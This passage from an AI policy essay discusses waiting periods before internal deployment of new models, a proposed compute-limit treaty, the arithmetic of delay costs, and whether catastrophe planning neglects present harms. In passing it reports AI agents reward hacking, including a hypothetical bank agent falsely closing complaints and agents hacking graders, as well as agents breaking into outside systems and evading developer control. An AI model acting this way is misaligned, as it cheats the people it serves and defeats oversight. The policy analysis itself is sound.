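For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company can't use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a similar rule could work. The company sends an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so that it can't secretly swap in another model. It may then use the model only for safety testing until the wait is over. The rule compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a company can't avoid it by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to fight a model that is already doing damage.

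The wait would provide less time than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in that model could affect both.

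Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

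Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. But Anthropic moved staff to security in the meantime and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were. A delay that hardly changes when advanced AI arrives can still be useful if people do safety work they would otherwise have skipped.

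The law itself may take longer. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### An international body or a ban

National laws can't bind companies in other countries, but the international institution that the Call for Control's signatories want to explore might be able to. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

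The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to go further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it. The treaty limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs:

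- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

The upper limit would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, although people could go on using existing models. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

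*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) says that bans have historically been more effective, but that it is hard to specify the harm they should prevent. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the limit would protect less as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, hurt financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

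### Resilience

Resilience means defences that help whatever form the danger takes, such as offline copies of important data, software without known security flaws, spare hospital capacity, and laboratories that can spot a new disease quickly. In 2017 malicious software wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers around the world. Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had taken that office offline. A planned offline copy would have worked as well, and would also help after an attack by an AI agent.

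This kind of plan holds up best against Collingridge's dilemma because it is useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. It suits the disasters that LEAP's experts thought most likely, such as cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure. But it mostly limits damage, and measures such as spare hospital beds would not stop a superintelligence that could find a way round every defence.

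### Asilomar and the atomic bomb

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments. Some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the experiments began to look safer than people had feared.

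People who favour early planning can point out that scientists acted before anyone was hurt and loosened the rules when the evidence changed, much as Collingridge advised. The delay also did little harm, since Americans could buy insulin made by altered bacteria from 1982. But the danger turned out to be small, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented anything. Most of the researchers worked in universities and depended on public grants, which gave the authorities leverage that they don't have over AI companies. The conference also left out biological weapons, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make them with the same techniques.

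The first attempt to control nuclear weapons internationally failed. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work. It offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks ended without an agreement. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Planning early did not help, because neither side trusted the other enough to go first.

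Later efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons did better. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and inspections helped, as did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. Inspection was also easier because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Advanced AI chips are somewhat similar, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes.

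### Whom the rules would favour

Some critics fear that safety rules will protect the companies that help to write them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's answer is to exempt small companies. He cites two state laws, in California and New York, that apply certain provisions only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare. Lawmakers could check by asking exempt companies what they spend on compliance.

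Amodei also guards against rules that mainly suit large companies. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. An industry looking only for protection would probably ask for the opposite.

Officials could also misuse a power to block models, for example by holding up a company that had criticised the president. Amodei therefore wants a defined procedure that rules out "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers government power to letting companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits. Court review and published reasons would reduce the danger of abuse but also slow decisions.

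Another objection is that restraint will give China the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, delaying American companies by four months would use up two-thirds of the lead, and the year or two that Amodei wants would use up all of it. He would protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, guarding models' weights, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. These measures could give the United States more time, but China objects to American technology restrictions, so they may also make an agreement harder to reach. Lifland would rather pause AI research first to show China that America is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China insisted on racing.

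Companies may also abandon voluntary promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American earlier in 2026 that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk has since endorsed the idea, but his endorsement isn't binding. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public. Voluntary measures may still be useful as trials. If Anthropic's 14-day wait proves easy to evade, lawmakers can learn that before they write it into law.

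### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, slowing AI down will mean that more people die.

Suppose AI medicine will eventually save N lives a year and a slowdown postpones it by D years. The delay would lead to about N × D more deaths, even if the treatments spread slowly, because every stage of their spread would come D years later. If a catastrophe would kill K people, the expected number of lives saved by the delay equals the number lost when the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe by N × D / K.

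Suppose AI medicine would save 5 million lives a year, about four times as many as LEAP's experts expected rapid progress to save from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. In a four-month delay, roughly what Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait, about 1.7 million people would die who could have been saved. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the risk by 0.021 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 4,800.

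| Lives saved per year | Delay | Lives lost to delay | Break-even fall in risk, if 8 billion would die | If 800 million would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 months | 0.33 million | 0.004 points | 0.04 points |
| 5 million | 4 months | 1.7 million | 0.021 points | 0.21 points |
| 30 million | 4 months | 10 million | 0.125 points | 1.25 points |
| 5 million | 10 years | 50 million | 0.63 points | 6.3 points |
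| 30 million | 10 years | 300 million | 3.75 points | 37.5 points |

A short delay is easy to justify for anyone who takes the danger seriously. If you put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, a four-month delay in the main example would be justified if it removed just 1/240 of that risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, who put the chance at 0.12 percent, would need the delay to remove about a sixth of the risk, which would be hard to achieve in four months.

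A ten-year ban is much harder to justify. If AI medicine would save 30 million people a year, about half of those who now die, the ban would have to cut a 5 percent risk of extinction by three-quarters to make up for the lives lost to the delay. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone will accept that delay, so the argument over a ban is largely about the size of the risk.

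The calculation assumes that a delay ends on schedule. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little progress, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Suppose a four-month pause had a 5 percent chance of leading to an extra 20 years without progress. That would add a year to the expected delay. In the main example, the expected loss of life would rise from 1.7 million to 6.7 million, and the fall in risk needed to justify the pause would rise from 0.021 to 0.083 percentage points. This is a stronger argument against a complete halt than against a waiting period, since companies could keep selling their existing models during one.

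The example probably overstates the medical harm of a waiting period, because scientists could keep using those models to look for drugs. It also counts every death equally, although many of the people new medicine would save are old, while a catastrophe would kill children too. But the break-even figures apply only if the delay lowers the risk. If nobody improved the safeguards during those four months, 1.7 million people would die without any reduction in the risk.

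## Does planning for later neglect harms today?

Slowing AI down may lead to deaths later by delaying new medicines, but some critics think that planning for a future catastrophe is already harming people. They say that talk of superintelligence draws attention, money and law away from people who need a regulator's help this year, such as a woman rejected by a hiring program that learned from years in which the company mostly hired men, or a man who sent his savings to a fraudster using a cloned copy of his daughter's voice.

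AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, has made one of the fullest versions of this case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized attention" that AGI receives. They mainly criticize strong longtermism for letting even a small chance of extinction outweigh any harm to people alive today. They argue that this calculation can't include human rights, because nobody can say how many wrongful rejections would be as bad as an extinction.

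In *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), the Brussels think tank CEPS objected that policymakers normally discount the future, partly because a predicted effect may never happen, but longtermists refuse to. It also said longtermists would rather discuss extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals, public offices and employers already use.

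These criticisms apply more to strong longtermism than to the case for starting early, which can be made by counting only people alive now and still holds with a discount rate. But AlgorithmWatch is still partly right about the arithmetic. The 8 million expected deaths from waiting five years in the earlier example include no future generations, yet they would outweigh almost any harm that a regulator of hiring software could point to.

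The charge of distraction can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the public stops caring about present harms, that money and officials' time go elsewhere, or that companies welcome rules about the future because such rules cost them little today.

### Does the public stop caring?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that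 differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen. In the third study, participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

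In the second study, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect is very unlikely to be a fall as large as 0.42.

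The experiments show that five headlines don't make people care less about bias immediately afterwards, but they don't show what years of coverage might do. Participants also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. But an editor with limited space or a senator with limited time has to choose which harms to focus on.

Other evidence suggests that present harms hold the public's attention well. Häggström (2024), who mainly sympathizes with AI safety, describes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first heard about AI safety were more willing to support work on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships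 or mental health. They think extinction campaigns have failed to keep people involved. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage focuses more on tangible social harms than research papers do.

### Money and officials

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result about readers' concern leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

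AI safety does attract far more philanthropy than the public's priorities would suggest. Estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By comparison, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a joint effort by ten foundations to spend $100 million a year for five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security.

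The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Humanity AI is only one source of money for work on present harms, and some of the safety money goes to subjects such as AI's effect on young people. A gap also doesn't show that safety work took money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, so an extra dollar for AI safety may come from global health rather than an audit of hiring software. Häggström cites a preliminary 2023 study in which AI ethics, the field that deals with present harms, gained attention and resources after that spring's warnings about extinction. Too much else changed that year to show that the warnings caused the gain, but it is some evidence against the idea that they simply drew resources away from present harms.

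Loi and colleagues also report that in 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that AI safety donors could reach lawmakers, but it doesn't show what effect they had.

State AI committees' reports don't suggest that fear of extinction has captured American lawmakers generally. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state committees that had published one. Eleven discussed unfair discrimination, and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes. The reports covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and industry had a lot of influence. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry. In these states, enthusiasm for AI competed with bias for lawmakers' attention more than fear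 of extinction did.

State laws show the same priorities. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 new laws that year on deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio). Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Efforts to address present harms did suffer one important setback. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination after Colorado cut back its 2024 law. But frontier laws also advanced slowly, and the Trump administration was pressuring states over AI laws in general, which Babwah Brennen thinks may have shaped what they passed.

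The clearest example of a shift in priorities is in Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other British regulators deal with discrimination, but they would struggle to match the institute's technical staff and its access to unreleased models. This is only one case, but it shows that the second version of the objection can come true.

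### Do companies prefer distant rules?

Loi and colleagues argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". A rule on copyright or working conditions costs these companies money now, which a rule about superintelligence may never do.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of this and found little. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI opposed earlier bills on frontier models before it endorsed the Illinois law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. A company would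 have had no reason to oppose such rules if it thought they would distract from present harms without restricting its business.

The best evidence that planning for later neglects harms today is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No amount of discrimination would be grounds for blocking a model, and the draft would also override some state laws.

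Hashim thought Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill read like business interests winning out over safety (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The company's head of federal affairs said it left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

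A company that warns of catastrophe may still propose rules it can easily accept. But many of the draft's angriest critics were AI safety advocates who wanted a stricter law, which suggests that their cause doesn't simply serve the companies.

Companies also have reason to work on the present harms that the law already punishes. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that this is why they tend to prioritise discrimination and hate speech over chatbot addiction and the loss of skills. Those neglected harms are happening now too, so work on one present harm can crowd out work on another.

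### Why some people refuse to choose

Present harms may make a catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. If years of fake videos have taught people to distrust every recording, they may not believe a government's real footage of an AI agent sabotaging a power station until it is too late. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then can't cooperate against any large threat. They complain that longtermists neglect this chain because it is hard to model.

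In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that the rules and partnerships people set up for today's problems may shape how they handle later ones. They also argue that people working on today's problems can use forecasts from those who focus on long-term concerns.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, looked for measures that both camps could support without compromise. He proposed making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, doing technical research that makes any AI safer, and bringing people who understand AI into government. He advised starting with present problems, because more people are interested in them, and expected the habits to last until long-term AI was close. This works only where the same measure helps with both present and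 long-term problems. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased material from training data might not reduce existential risk.

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a 2024 Lawfare article by Tokson, Arbel and Lin, argues that fear of catastrophe can win support for regulation from people who don't usually worry about privacy or discrimination. It adds that rules on present harms give later lawmakers something to amend. But concern about frontier models didn't save Colorado's discrimination law, so it is risky to rely on such fear to protect rules on present harms.

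In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) argue that people should judge a risk's seriousness separately from the politics of discussing it. They compare society to a chemical company that faces spills this year and the eventual collapse of its business model. Competent managers would plan for both by placing each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, then deciding whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in impact.

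They are right that a chief executive's motives don't make an accident more or less likely. But they admit that choosing which risks to put on the grid is political, and they doubt the grid would satisfy critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who regards talk of extinction as a distraction tactic. The grid also can't settle AlgorithmWatch's objection, because someone still has to decide how much impact a violated right has.

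### Incident reports

California and New York already require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. A broader version of this rule could serve both camps.

A bank's AI customer-service agent might earn points for every complaint it closes and learn to mark complaints as settled when they aren't. Customers would then lose refunds the bank owes them. This would be reward hacking, as when OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grading program. The bank's report would record which model it used, what the agent did, how long nobody noticed, and what stopped it. A consumer regulator could use the report to order refunds, and safety researchers could use it to learn how often the model cheats in real work, which tests don't reliably show.

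Whether the rule helps both camps depends on what counts as an incident. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A rule for frontier developers would not have covered this case, because no frontier model was involved and a public office did the harm. To cover such cases, the rule would have to let victims file reports and apply to organisations that use AI.

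That would produce many more reports. If 50,000 arrived each year and each took two hours to read, reading them would take about 60 full-time staff. A report of an agent escaping its test environment could wait for weeks behind thousands of reports about billing errors, so the regulator would need a separate queue for urgent cases. Solving these problems would cost money, but neither camp would have to give up its aim.

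### Open models

Hiring more staff would not resolve the conflict over open models. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test it for bias without asking permission, a hospital in Nairobi can adapt it to Swahili, and no single company controls who may use it. People who worry about concentrated power want this. People who fear catastrophe reply that anyone can remove the safeguards and that the copies can't be recalled.

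The two sides don't match the two camps exactly, because openness also does harm today. Teenagers have used open image models to make fake nude pictures of classmates. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on immediate harms might usefully deter some open development.

One compromise is to give approved researchers access to closed models so they can look for bias, but the hospital would still depend on a company that could raise its price or withdraw the model. Another is to allow open release only below a certain level of dangerous ability. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct favours caution near that line, because a company can publish a model later but can't take it back once it's published. The hospital would then have to do without the open models held back, although it had done nothing dangerous.

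### Do "near-term" and "long-term" still mean anything?

Häggström proposed dropping these labels in 2024. Many experts' estimates of when AI might rival humanity had fallen from decades to less than ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if it might happen this decade. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast puts superhuman AI researchers in 2027, which makes "long-term" an even odder label.

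An undated essay from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, recommended focusing on a middle range, 5 to 15 years ahead. Problems in that range should be close enough to predict while still leaving time to prevent them. If the shortest forecasts are right, superhuman AI will arrive before that range begins.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also no longer match events. AI agents acting against their developers' wishes used to be considered a long-term concern, but in 2026 such agents broke into other organisations' systems. People often list mass unemployment as a near-term harm, though it is still a forecast. It is more useful to ask how good the evidence for a harm is and whether people could undo the harm.

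| Harm | Usual label | Evidence | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Near-term | Documented cases | Partly, with compensation |
| Mass unemployment | Near-term | Disputed forecasts | Partly, over years |
| Agents breaking into systems | Long-term | Cases in 2026 | Yes, so far |
| Extinction after loss of control | Long-term | Indirect and disputed | No |

Short forecasts make the labels less useful but increase the competition for attention. When superintelligence seemed decades away, a government could deal with hiring software first and leave the rest for later. If superintelligence might arrive within two years, a committee has to consider both in the same session, and a senator with little time has a harder choice between them.
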